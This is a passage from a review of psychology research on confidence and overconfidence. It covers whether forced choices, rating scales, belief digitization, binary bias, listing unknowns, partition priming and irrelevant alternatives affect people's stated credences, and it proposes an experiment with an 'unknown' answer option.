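The researchers asked entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States whether they would accept or reject a business venture, such as making a laundry additive. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four items about topics such as market size and production. Earlier tests had shown that these items favoured neither decision. The 68 people in the analysis still read them as supporting whichever decision they were leaning towards, by an average of 1.4 points out of a possible 4. Their average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a scale from 0 (no preference)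 to 100 (certainty).

The study had no comparison group that read the same items without having to decide, so deciding may not have caused the rise in confidence. After each item, the entrepreneurs could mark a midpoint labelled "50–50 I could go either way", so their confidence grew even though they were free to stay undecided until the end. The reported average rise is probably too high, because the analysis left out 8 people who never leaned either way and 12 who were certain from the start and so could not become surer.

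### People who chose and people who were given an answer

A more direct test is to have some people choose an answer while others rate an answer the researchers picked. Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990) did this with 104 students and general-knowledge questions in *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice*. Chow (1999) describes the study's three groups in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*. One group chose between two answers and rated their choice, another rated an answer the researchers had circled arbitrarily, and the third rated their chance of answering correctly without answering.

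Sniezek and colleagues found that the choosers were the least overconfident and got more questions right. The students who rated a circled answer were the most overconfident. The researchers had predicted that the choosers would be the most overconfident, because people feel committed to an answer they have picked themselves. After seeing the results, they suggested that a circle draws attention to one answer, whereas choosing makes people consider both.

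Ronis and Yates had made the same prediction in 1987, drawing on the theory of cognitive dissonance, and had also found the opposite. According to Chow, 128 students answered questions about general knowledge and forthcoming basketball games in one of three ways:

- They chose an answer and rated it from 0% to 100%.
- They chose an answer and rated it from 50% to 100%.
- They rated a circled answer from 0% to 100% without choosing.

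Overconfidence was 9.8 percentage points with the first method, 16.5 with the third, and in between with the second. The researchers had told the students that a coin toss decided which answer to circle. Even so, the students who did not choose gave the circled answers higher ratings than the choosers did, so they may have taken the circle as a hint. If so, part of the difference came from the circle rather than the absence of a choice.

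A later experiment by Scherer and De La Castro (1998) found, as the others had predicted, that choosers were more confident, more overconfident and less well calibrated than people who rated a circled answer. But Chow, whose thesis Scherer supervised, then ran a similar comparison and found less overconfidence among the choosers. This difference was significant only among participants who had received information meant to make them care about doing well.

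In the finance quiz, Sieck and colleagues left out the circles. Participants who did not choose an answer rated both options, and the researchers counted the higher-rated one as their answer. Those who chose were again less overconfident and got more answers right. The researchers suggest that choosing an answer and then being asked about confidence makes people think about the question a second time, and they may then consider the option they had neglected.

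Four of these five experiments therefore found less overconfidence among people who chose. That counts against the claim that having to choose inflates confidence. It is weaker evidence that choosing makes people more cautious, because of the circles and how the researchers converted the ratings.

### Judging somebody else's answer

Another comparison group is people who rate somebody else's answer. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, ran three such experiments, each with a different task: naming a country from its outline and a few facts, dating a historical event, and choosing drugs for a simulated psychiatric patient. Observers saw the answers and rated the chance that each was right, or that the treatment would work.

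| Task | Success rate | Confidence of those who answered | Confidence of observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| Dating an event | 23% | 43% | 47% |
| Treating a patient | 27% | 60% | 53% |

The people who answered were less confident than the observers about countries and more confident about treatments. For dates, the difference was not significant. (An answer counted as correct if the true year fell within a set range around the guess.)

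Someone trying to name a country probably thinks of several candidates before settling on one, and may still have the others in mind when stating their confidence. The observer sees only the final answer. A true/false question leaves no other candidates to think of, so it is closer to one of Koehler's 1994 experiments, in which everyone saw the full list of possible answers. In that experiment, the people who chose were more confident than the observers.

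This could happen even if choosing made no one more confident, because people choose answers that they find likely and others may disagree. Suppose one person is 80% sure that a statement is true and another is 60% sure that it is false. Their average confidence in their own answers is 70%. If they rate each other's answers, the second person gives "true" 40% and the first gives "false" 20%, an average of only 30%. Koehler and Harvey make the same point. To find out whether choosing raised confidence, researchers would have to compare the choosers with people who held similar views beforehand.

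Some observers also had to give their own answer before rating the one they had seen. This did not significantly lower their confidence in any of the experiments. In the dating task, their own answers were on average 82 years from the guess they had seen, whereas two people who had guessed separately differed by 167 years. The observers may have taken their own answer as independent support for the first one, although the first had influenced it.

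### Campbell's seven studies

A person can also state a probability for each answer without picking one. *Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024) tested this in seven studies and found that people who gave a probability for each answer were more confident in their favourite than people who chose an answer and then rated it. Giving probabilities had seemed likely to reduce overconfidence, since it makes people consider that their favourite may be wrong.

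In most of the studies, participants judged which of two pictures had more dots. The pictures in the hardest pair had 80 and 82 dots. One group divided 100% between the two pictures, while the other picked a picture and rated their confidence in it from 0% to 100%. Campbell compared the two groups' confidence in the answers they favoured, which she calls peak confidence. She registered her plans in advance for four of the seven studies, and the other three were exploratory.

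| Study | Participants | Peak confidence, both answers rated | Peak confidence, choice first | Share of choosers' ratings below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 247 students | 71% | 55% | 31% |
| 5 | 700 online workers | 72% | 65% | 15% |
| 6 | 503 online workers who picked their format | 68% | 65% | 12% |
| 7 | 968 online workers | 81% | 77% | 8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in any of these studies. The gap in confidence was generally larger for harder questions. In Study 6, participants could pick the format they preferred, so the two groups in the table were not randomly assigned. Another 99 people had no preference and received a format at random, and they showed a similar gap, 67% against 62%. The gap remained in Study 7, where participants judged which of two faces was older and could earn tickets in a $50 lottery by giving accurate probabilities.

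Some participants in Study 6 believed that choosing an answer raised their confidence in it, although the averages suggest the opposite. One preferred to rate both answers because "the act of choosing itself has an effect" and would lead to overestimating confidence. Another liked choosing first because it seemed to bring more certainty.

The last column of the table helps explain why. When there are only two answers, a person who gives their chosen answer 30% should have chosen the other one. Yet in Study 4, 45% of the choosers' ratings for the hardest question were below 50%. Some people may take 0% to mean "I am only guessing" instead of "I am certainly wrong". Ratings below 50% lower the choosers' average. In the other group, the two probabilities add up to 100%, so the higher one cannot be below 50%.

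When Campbell removed the choosers' ratings below 50%, the gap between the groups was no longer significant in Studies 5, 6 and 7. In Study 4 it shrank but remained significant (p = .038). This shows that the original gap is poor evidence that choosing makes people less sure. It does not prove that the formats have the same effect, because removing answers from only one group means the comparison is no longer between random groups. The studies also give no sign that choosing makes people surer, since even after the removal the choosers' averages were no higher than the other group's in Studies 4 and 5.

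Study 5 also asked people to predict the toss of a fair coin, where the right confidence is 50%. Here Campbell converted the choosers' low ratings, so that 25% for tails counted as 75% for heads. Confidence averaged 55% for choosers and 52% for those who rated both sides, not a significant difference.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided the problem by measuring everyone's confidence the same way. In one of their ten studies, 511 people predicted the winners of American football games. Some then gave a probability for each of eight ranges of the final margin, while others gave a single range they were 90% sure would contain it. Finally, everyone rated how likely their predicted winner was to win.

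Across the ten studies, giving a probability for every outcome usually raised people's confidence in their prediction and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected confidence to fall. They concluded that going through the possibilities tends to reinforce what people already believe. All their participants also made a prediction, so the studies do not compare choosing with not choosing. But they show that a richer set of answers does not always make people more cautious.

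### How a scale can create overconfidence

Many studies of confidence, including both experiments by Koriat and colleagues, use a scale that starts at 50%. This seems sensible for a question with two answers, because nobody should choose the one they think is less likely. But people don't report their confidence precisely, and on this scale guessers can err only upward.

Suppose 100 people have no idea whether a statement is true, so each has a credence of 50% in it. When asked for a number, half say 60% and half say 40%. The average depends on how the researcher collects the numbers.

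| Method | Numbers recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Choose, then rate the choice from 0% to 100% | 60% and 40% | 50% |
| Choose, then rate the choice from 50% to 100% | 60% and 50% | 55% |
| Rate without choosing, with the likelier answer counted as the choice | 60% and 60% | 60% |

With the second method, people who would have said 40% have to say 50%. With the third, the researcher treats 40% for "true" as 60% for "false". Over many such statements, all three groups will be right half the time. The groups therefore seem overconfident by 0, 5 and 10 percentage points respectively, although they all have the same credence.

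Ronis and Yates used these three methods and found overconfidence in the same order. Sieck and colleagues used the second method for people who chose an answer and rated the options together, and the third for the matching group that did not choose. Campbell in effect compared the first method with the third. In this example, removing the ratings below 50% from the first row leaves only the 60% ratings, and the gap disappears, much as it did in Campbell's studies.

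So random error might explain much of the evidence that choosing lowers confidence. But for pure guesses, it gives no reason why choosers should get more answers right, as they did in several experiments. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge that random error can produce overconfidence by itself, and that other researchers think error and unusually tricky questions account for all of it. They reply that such theories don't predict which ways of asking should produce more error. The example above does provide such a prediction for one kind of error, but only for how researchers convert the answers.

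Letting everyone use the full scale removes the problem only if researchers also treat all answers the same way. The simplest method is to ask everyone, whichever box they ticked, how likely the statement is to be true.

### Choosing what one has overestimated

People can also be too confident in the answers they choose even when choosing doesn't change their confidence. Suppose two restaurants both deserve a score of 70 out of 100. A diner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 60, and the diner goes to the one with the higher estimate. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is 80. The average estimate for the chosen restaurant is therefore (80 + 80 + 80 + 60)/4, or 75, which is 5 points too high. The diner made this overestimate before choosing, and it was often the reason for the choice.

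People are more likely to choose an option if they overestimate its value. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports four studies in which students and managers acted as if they were unaware of this and were too optimistic about the options they chose. The effect was stronger when the options were close in value, when people were less certain of those values and when there were more options. This overoptimism can arise without any wish to justify the decision afterwards.

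The same thing happens with true/false questions. If someone's memory misleads them towards one answer, they will be more likely to tick it and too confident that it is correct. Their average confidence in the answers they tick will be too high, but it would have been just as high if they had never seen the form. Overconfidence in chosen answers therefore doesn't show that choosing them caused it.

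### One statement or two

A true/false question is about one statement, while in many of the experiments above people picked one of two answers. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) worked out how much confidence can reasonably differ between these formats in *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks*.

Suppose someone is 80% sure of statement A and 40% sure of an unrelated statement B. In 100 such pairs, a well-calibrated person should expect the following:

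- Both statements are true in 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 pairs.
- Only A is true in 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 pairs.
- Only B is true in 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 pairs.
- Neither statement is true in 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 pairs.

If the person then learns that exactly one of the two is true, only the 48 and the 8 remain. Confidence in A should rise to 48/56, or 86%, and confidence in B should fall to 14%. The person has learned something from the format of the question, so it is correct to become surer of A.

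In one experiment, students rated 60 general-knowledge statements one at a time, then again in 30 pairs, knowing that one statement in each pair was true. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave students imaginary confidence levels for single statements and asked how these should change once the statements were paired. In both, students gave too little weight to the competing statement.

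The size of this error is easiest to see in odds, the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds are 4 for A and 2/3 for B. Dividing A's odds by B's gives 6, so the correct confidence in A is 86%. The students' answers fitted a formula that first raises B's odds to a power of about 0.55, which weakens their effect and gives odds of 5, or 83%. If B's credence were 70% instead, the correct confidence in A would be 63%, but the formula gives 72%. Neglecting the alternative therefore makes people slightly too cautious when the alternative is weak and overconfident when it is strong.

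Some students were told to make the two ratings add up to 100%, and many of them seem to have used a simple average. If they had given A 80% and B 40%, they would average the 80% with the 60% left over from B's rating. This would lower their confidence in A to 70%, when it should have risen.

These calculations raise a doubt about the separate ratings in the finance quiz. To compare them with the other ratings, Sieck and colleagues divided the rating of the chosen option by the sum of both ratings. This would turn 80% and 40% into 67%, whereas the calculation for unrelated statements gives 86%. Their formula is correct if the two options cannot both be true, but then nobody should have rated them 80% and 40%, which add up to more than 100%. Some of the reduction in overconfidence may therefore come from the formula rather than from people considering each option more carefully.

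### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether a missing "unknown" option raises confidence, researchers could give everyone the same statements and randomly assign each person to one of two forms. One form would offer "true" and "false", and the other would add "unknown". On the next screen, everyone, including those who had ticked "unknown", would state how likely the statement was to be true, from 0% to 100%.

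The statements should not be vague, and the instructions should explain that "unknown" means "I don't know" and that the choice of form has nothing to do with the answers.

Researchers could test this by showing people a jar of 60 red and 40 blue beads for a second, and then asking about the statement "A bead drawn at random from this jar will be red". The correct credence is 60%. They could compare the two groups' average ratings without converting any numbers or considering which box people had ticked. Random errors in the ratings would largely cancel out. If the average was 70% with two boxes and 60% with three, having to choose would have raised confidence in the more likely answer. A lower average with two boxes, or no difference, would count against the claim.

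A third group could state a probability without ticking a box first. This would show whether the two-box form raised confidence or the "unknown" box lowered it. Adding general-knowledge statements would show whether the result applies beyond beads. For these statements, researchers would have to check whether people who had to choose gave more extreme ratings without becoming more accurate.

Researchers would need many answers to detect overconfidence of this size, because it reduces accuracy only slightly. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If 60% of these statements are true, someone who always says 60% averages 0.24, and someone who always says 70% averages 0.25.

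The analysis must also include people who answer "unknown". Suppose 60 out of 100 people are 55% sure that a statement is true and the other 40 are 90% sure. Their average confidence is 69%. If the first 60 tick "unknown" and the researcher leaves them out, the average becomes 90%. Adding the "unknown" option would then seem to have made people much more confident, although nobody had changed their mind.

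None of the studies described here included this experiment, though other studies may have. Street and Kingstone varied the "unsure" option but did not measure confidence, and Campbell, who did measure it, offered no "unknown" box.

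## Dropping the less likely answer and the missing evidence

People can state a sensible credence and then misuse it, or be overconfident because they never considered what they don't know. They can make either error even when they aren't limited to answering "true" or "false". Psychologists have good evidence for both errors, but hardly any of it comes from comparing people who could answer "unknown" with people who couldn't.

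### What it costs to treat 70% as 100%

Belief digitization, or reasoning from a likely hypothesis as if it were certain, can lead to poor judgements. Suppose a car won't start, and the driver thinks there is a 70% chance that the battery is flat and a 30% chance that the starter motor has failed. Jump leads have a 90% chance of starting the car if the battery is flat, and a 10% chance if the motor has failed. The chance that they will work is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. A driver who digitizes ignores the possibility that the motor has failed and estimates the chance at 90%.

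The error equals the probability of the neglected hypothesis times the difference between the two predictions, here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If both hypotheses gave the jump leads the same chance, forgetting one of them would cause no error. The error can also be an underestimate. The jump leads have a 34% chance of failing, but the digitizing driver puts it at 10%.

Over many such breakdowns, drivers who said 90% would be right 66% of the time, making them overconfident by 24 percentage points. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome would be 0.22 for drivers who said 66% and 0.28 for those who said 90%. Drivers who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than those who said 90%, despite using no information about the car. The overconfidence doesn't matter if the driver only has to decide whether the jump leads are worth trying, but it matters a good deal if the driver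 cancels the tow truck.

### Snails in a lake

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, found this error across eight studies. Participants learned about two hypotheses that both fitted the information they had, although one was more plausible. They gave the less plausible hypothesis some probability when asked, but ignored it when they made predictions. This happened whether that hypothesis was more complicated, fitted the evidence less well or had a lower stated probability.

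*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), a conference paper on some of this work, describes the method. In one story, a lake has lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. The simpler explanation is that juga snails caused both losses. The other is that scuta snails killed off the fish and aspera snails killed off the crayfish. Participants also learned whether bacteria "occasionally" or "usually" spread in lakes with each kind of infestation, and then estimated the chance that bacteria would spread in this lake.

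Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the less likely explanation should raise that estimate, because that explanation may be true. The table shows the average estimates of people who rated or chose the likelier explanation as expected.

| What participants did or learned | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier one | "Usually" for the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one explanation | 51% | 72% | 49% |
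| Gave each explanation a probability | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| Learned that the probabilities were about 65% and 35% | 66% | 71% | 61% |
| Also learned that the two words meant about 20% and 80% | 34% | 65% | 48% |

In the first three experiments, the less likely explanation never raised the estimate. Johnson and colleagues worried that choosing an explanation might have made people concentrate on it, so in the second experiment they asked for probabilities instead and put the question about bacteria on a separate page. Participants gave the two explanations average probabilities of 66% and 34%, but still ignored the less likely one. Digitization therefore doesn't depend on a forced choice. In earlier experiments on sorting objects into categories, people also neglected the less likely category, whether or not they were asked to pick one.

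Choosing may still have had some effect. The more likely explanation raised estimates by 21 points among people who had chosen an explanation, but by only 10 among people who had given probabilities. Johnson and colleagues could not tell whether choosing had increased the effect or giving probabilities had reduced it. The two groups also took part in separate experiments with different page layouts, so the difference is only weak evidence that a forced choice makes people rely more on the explanation they favour.

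The second experiment was also a weak test of whether people ignored the less likely explanation. If an explanation with a 66% chance raised estimates by 10 points, one with a 34% chance should have raised them by only about 5, which is hard to detect with 72 people. In a comparison based on each person's own probabilities, people did give the less likely explanation too little weight (p = .016).

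The fourth experiment, which gave people all the numbers, had the most encouraging result. The correct answers were 20%, 59% and 41%. People's answers were too high overall, but the less likely explanation raised them by 14 points, two thirds of the correct 21, so people know that it matters. Johnson and colleagues suggest that complete figures let people treat the question as a maths problem. Without them, people have to imagine what would happen under each explanation, and the 2020 paper concludes that they find it hard to imagine more than one such world.

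In Johnson and colleagues' account, people reasoning in several steps round off the result of one step before starting the next. This account may be incomplete. *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, a study based on a well-known puzzle about a taxi and an unreliable witness, found that many people treated probabilities as all-or-nothing even though the researchers had supplied them directly.

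### Stock prices

People might take more care when money is involved. Johnson and Hill (2017) tested this in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* with stories about the stock market. In one, a foreign government is considering increasing public spending, and participants learn whether the US market is likely to rise if spending goes up and if it goes down. They rated the chance of each policy and then the chance that the market would rise.

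People gave a rise a 29% chance when it was unlikely under both policies, and a 73% chance when it was likely under the expected policy. When it was likely only under the less expected policy, they gave it a 30% chance. Yet they gave that policy a 17% chance, and their own ratings implied that the chance of a rise should have been about 38%. The results were similar for the shares of individual companies, though the shortfall there was not quite significant (p = .089).

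In a later experiment, analysts in the story gave the less likely policy a 30% chance, and participants predicted the market's value in three months. The less likely policy should have raised their average forecast by about 1.4 percentage points, but it raised it by 0.04. One objection is that participants were reporting the single most likely price, which would justify paying little attention to the less likely policy. Johnson and Hill reply that this would explain the result only if every participant had read the question that way. The objection also does not apply to the earlier experiments, which asked for a probability.

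People who said they had more experience of investing were no better at this (r = .02). The participants were online workers, so professional investors might still do better. Johnson and Hill also see some sense in the shortcut, because real predictions can involve long chains of reasoning, and someone who can follow only one possibility at each step should follow the most likely one. But that person loses track of the uncertainty. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 34%.

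Neither set of experiments offered an "unknown" option, so they support digitization as a mechanism but don't show that a "don't know" box would remedy it. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because most participants could state any probability they liked, did so sensibly, and then didn't use it. A driver who ticked "unknown" for the battery would avoid saying 90%, but would also have no way to get to 66%.

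### Sorting evidence into two piles

*The Binary Bias* (Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, 2018) reports a different kind of simplification, found in studies of 1,851 people. The binary bias is a tendency to sort graded evidence into two categories and summarise it by the difference between them.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes an online study in which 605 people each read 17 claims on one topic. Some read that groups of scientists had found a new medication to make hunger twice as likely, four times less likely, and so on. Participants then rated their overall impression. Their ratings followed what Fisher and Keil call the imbalance score, the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, with strong and weak claims counting equally. The first claim they read also influenced their ratings. The same bias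 appeared when people judged bar charts, menu prices and factories' carbon dioxide emissions.

Suppose five equally large trials test a drug for high blood pressure. In three trials the drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point, and in the other two it raises it by 6 points. The imbalance score is 3 − 2, in favour of the drug. Someone who counts trials will therefore recommend the drug, even though it raised blood pressure by an average of (6 + 6 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5, or 1.8 points.

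Digitizing means dropping the less likely hypothesis altogether. Someone with the binary bias hasn't done this, because they count the evidence on both sides, though they forget how strong each piece is. The binary bias can also occur without any uncertainty, as when people can read every price on a menu. And the summary of the evidence can take more than two values, since 17 claims can produce an imbalance score anywhere from −17 to 17.

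The people in the 605-person study answered on a rating scale, so a true-or-false form didn't cause their bias. Fisher and Keil varied the evidence and how they displayed it, not whether people could answer "unknown". Their studies show that people lose information before they answer, so adding an "unknown" option would not restore it.

### Beliefs that people describe as all-or-nothing

If people sometimes reason as though their beliefs were simply true or false, they may also see some of their beliefs that way. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students whether they agreed with each of 20 claims on politics, religion, morality and science. The students then chose between two descriptions of their view, "I believe this is true (as opposed to believing it is false)" and "I believe this is true with some probability x%". Finally, they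 gave a probability for every claim, whichever description they had chosen.

On average, the students described 8.7 of their 20 beliefs as probabilistic and the rest as all-or-nothing. The more extreme the probability they gave a belief, the more likely they were to call it all-or-nothing. But among beliefs given the same probability, they were more likely to call scientific beliefs probabilistic than political, moral or religious ones. They also tended to call a belief all-or-nothing if they thought it morally good to hold it, or if it was about what ought to be the case.

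Nelson and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two people who both think nuclear power is safe and would both put the chance at 80%. One just believes it, while the other thinks of it as probable. The second description includes a chance of being wrong, and the researchers expected it to go with intellectual humility, the recognition that one's views might be mistaken. People who were humbler in general did not describe more of their beliefs as probabilistic. But in two further studies of about 270 US adults each, people were humbler about the particular beliefs they described that way. When humility about an issue was one standard deviation higher, the odds of the probabilistic description were roughly twice as high for political beliefs and about 2.5 times as high for moral ones.

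People draw the same distinction when they judge other people's beliefs. According to Nelson and colleagues, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) described characters who believed that someone was innocent of a crime, either because of the evidence or out of loyalty. Participants were more likely to call the belief probabilistic when it rested on evidence. The link is less clear for people's own beliefs. Among the students, stronger evidence went with all-or-nothing descriptions. Among the adults, it went with probabilistic descriptions of moral beliefs, but with neither kind of description for political beliefs.

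These results concern how people describe their beliefs, which may not match how they reason from them. The participants in the snail experiments gave probabilities when asked and then reasoned as if they hadn't. The method also left no room for suspended judgement, because everyone had to agree or disagree with each claim before describing their view. In about 9% of their later ratings, the students gave the side they had picked less than a 50% chance of being true. Some of those students may have been undecided or changed their minds. An "undecided" option would have helped to tell which, but Nelson and colleagues didn't offer one, so they can't say whether offering it would make people see fewer of their beliefs as all-or-nothing.

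### Listing what one does not know

In digitization, people drop a possibility they have already acknowledged. They may also be overconfident because they never think of evidence they lack. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns* (2017), give the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons in 2003. The analyst might know that such weapons need enriched uranium, yet never ask whether Iraq had any. Noticing this gap wouldn't change what the analyst knows about Iraq, but it should probably make the analyst less confident.

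In their first study, 134 students answered questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For three of the questions, they also listed their reasons for being more or less confident. On those three, their confidence averaged 67.4% and they got 62.2% right, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown). Each extra point on this scale went with 3.1 percentage points less confidence and 3.8 percentage points less overconfidence. Independent raters also judged how strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer, but their ratings predicted confidence much less well.

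The students who mentioned more unknowns may have done so because they already felt unsure. The other two studies therefore told people what to write. Before stating their confidence, some people wrote down two facts they didn't know that would have helped them answer, such as what kind of car a particular model is. Others wrote two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected, a method Koriat and colleagues had introduced earlier.

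The second study had 254 participants and used questions with four possible answers. A third group answered them without writing anything. The third study had 250 participants and used questions with two possible answers. Everyone answered ten questions without a prompt, then ten more with one of the two prompts.

| Study and prompt | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four answers:** no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
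| **Four answers:** reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| **Four answers:** unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| **Two answers:** before giving reasons for the rejected answer | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| **Two answers:** while giving them | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |
| **Two answers:** before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| **Two answers:** while listing them | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |

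Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more than arguing for a rejected answer did. The reductions were 8.0 and 6.3 points with four answers, and 4.7 and 1.1 points with two, but the difference between the methods was not statistically significant in either study. There is better evidence that the methods work differently. Listing unknowns lowered confidence in both studies. With four answers, arguing for a rejected one did not change confidence but helped people get more questions right, perhaps because it led some of them to switch to a better answer. The four-answer study also put this method at a disadvantage, because people argued for only one of the three answers they had rejected.

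People were also overconfident in the four-answer study, by 23.5 points without a prompt, which was much more than in the two-answer study. This difference doesn't show that extra answers cause overconfidence, because the two studies used different people and different questions, and Walters and colleagues thought the four-answer questions might have been unusually hard.

Noticing a gap in one's knowledge isn't always a reason to be less confident. Someone drawing a bead from a jar in which 80% of the beads are red doesn't know which bead will come out, but should stay 80% confident of red, because the 80% already allows for that. A prompt that lowered everyone's confidence would therefore make well-calibrated people underconfident. In the two-answer study, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people were normally overconfident. On the other topics,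 where people were slightly underconfident, it made almost no difference (−2.6 and −3.9 points). This is the desired pattern, though the difference between the two kinds of topic was only marginally significant (p = .063).

Walters and colleagues expect the prompt to help only people who know enough to recognise what is missing. For example, an analyst who has never heard of enriched uranium won't list it as missing.

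Participants in these studies couldn't answer "don't know". They wrote down two specific things they didn't know about each question and then still had to choose an answer. The results support the idea that people neglect missing evidence, but they don't show that an "unknown" option would remind anyone of it, because someone can tick "don't know" without thinking of anything specific that is missing.

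### The pull towards equal shares

The number of answers people have in mind can affect their credences too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found that the probabilities people assign are too close to 1/n, where n is the number of possibilities listed. They suggest that people start by giving every possibility the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. This bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

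Sometimes wording alone changes how many possibilities a question suggests. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), compared two questions about the coming week. One asks how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day, which suggests two possibilities (it will be or it won't). The other asks how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but dividing the probability equally among the possibilities gives it 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second.

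*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgement as a weighted average of a person's own assessment and an equal share for each possibility. Suppose someone would give Sunday a 20% chance on the evidence alone, and gives the evidence and the equal share the same weight. The wording with two possibilities then leads to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50%, or 35%, and the wording with seven leads to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 14%, or 17%.

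In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. The table gives the median answer for each question.

| Question | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests many | Equal share with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Sport | 20% | 15% | 14% |
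| Share prices | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Weather, five days of seven | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Job offer, one candidate of ten | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All the differences were in the expected direction, and all but the one for share prices were statistically significant. In the question covering five days, the wording with more possibilities raised people's answers, which rules out the explanation that such wording simply makes everything seem less likely. But the effects were weaker than in 2003. When people chose between two payments, one of which depended on an uncertain event, the wording made no significant difference to how many took the risk. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as mixed.

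On a true/false question the equal share is 1/2, so someone whose evidence supports a 70% credence will be drawn down towards 50%. This makes them less sure of the more likely answer, which is the opposite of what critics of true/false questions fear. The pull raises confidence only in the less likely answer, as when people overestimate the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day.

These experiments changed how many possibilities people had in mind, but didn't test the effect of letting them say that they didn't know. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* comes closer to testing the effect of that option. In two studies, people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of one number, so someone with no idea could have answered "anywhere from 0% to 100%". People's answers still depended on the number of possibilities even though they could express ignorance in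 this way, but a range of probabilities is not the same as a "don't know" box.

### Adding an answer nobody would choose

Adding an obviously wrong option can make people more confident in their answer, though it should make almost no difference. In *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions*, Comay, Della Bella and colleagues showed people two shapes of similar size and asked which was larger. On half the trials they added a third shape that was obviously too small. People chose it 7 times in more than 11,000 trials. It barely changed accuracy, but 72 of the 99 people in the analysis were more confident, on average, when it was there, whether their answers were right or wrong.

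Other researchers had already found this "dud-alternative effect" in memory tests and police line-ups. There are two main explanations. People may compare their chosen answer with the average of the others, which a dud lowers. Or they may compare it with each of the others and add up the differences, so a dud adds a large difference to the total. Suppose the evidence that each of three shapes is the largest has strengths of 10, 8 and 2. Without the third shape, the first leads by 2 under both explanations. With it, the lead is 10 − 5 = 5 if people use the average, and 2 + 8 = 10 if they add up the differences.

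Comay and colleagues found the effect again with up to three duds, but not in a task in which people sorted what they saw into categories. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020) describes an earlier task of that sort, with three categories, in which confidence depended on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. On this account, someone whose probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5% will feel less sure than someone whose probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, although both have an even chance of being right. A question with only two answers can't reveal this, because the probability of the more likely answer determines the gap.

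*A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, a small study from 2024, fits the older explanations better. People judged which of three colours had the most dots. They were much more accurate when the numbers were 98, 72 and 60 than when they were 98, 84 and 48, but no more confident. The gap between the top two colours is 26 dots in the first case and 14 in the second, so on Li and Ma's account confidence should have differed. If people instead compare their choice with the average of the other two colours, confidence should be the same, because that average is 66 dots in both cases.

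These researchers all changed the substantive answers or the evidence for them. Their results show that confidence can depend on answers that people reject, but they didn't test what happens when people are allowed to decline to answer.

### A draw is not a "don't know"

Findings from studies of extra alternatives may not apply to unknown options, even though both turn a two-answer question into a three-answer one. Suppose a form asks who will win a football match and lists only the home team and the away team. Adding "draw" gives people another way the match could end. If a fan thinks the home team has a 50% chance of winning and the away team 30%, the draw has the remaining 20%. A draw can turn out to be the right answer, as "cannot be determined" can in a logic puzzle, so a fan who learns that a draw is impossible should raise the home team's chance to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

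No match ends in a "don't know", so adding that box should leave the home team's chance at 50%. If 20% of the fans tick it, that figure is the share who declined to name a result, not the probability of any outcome.

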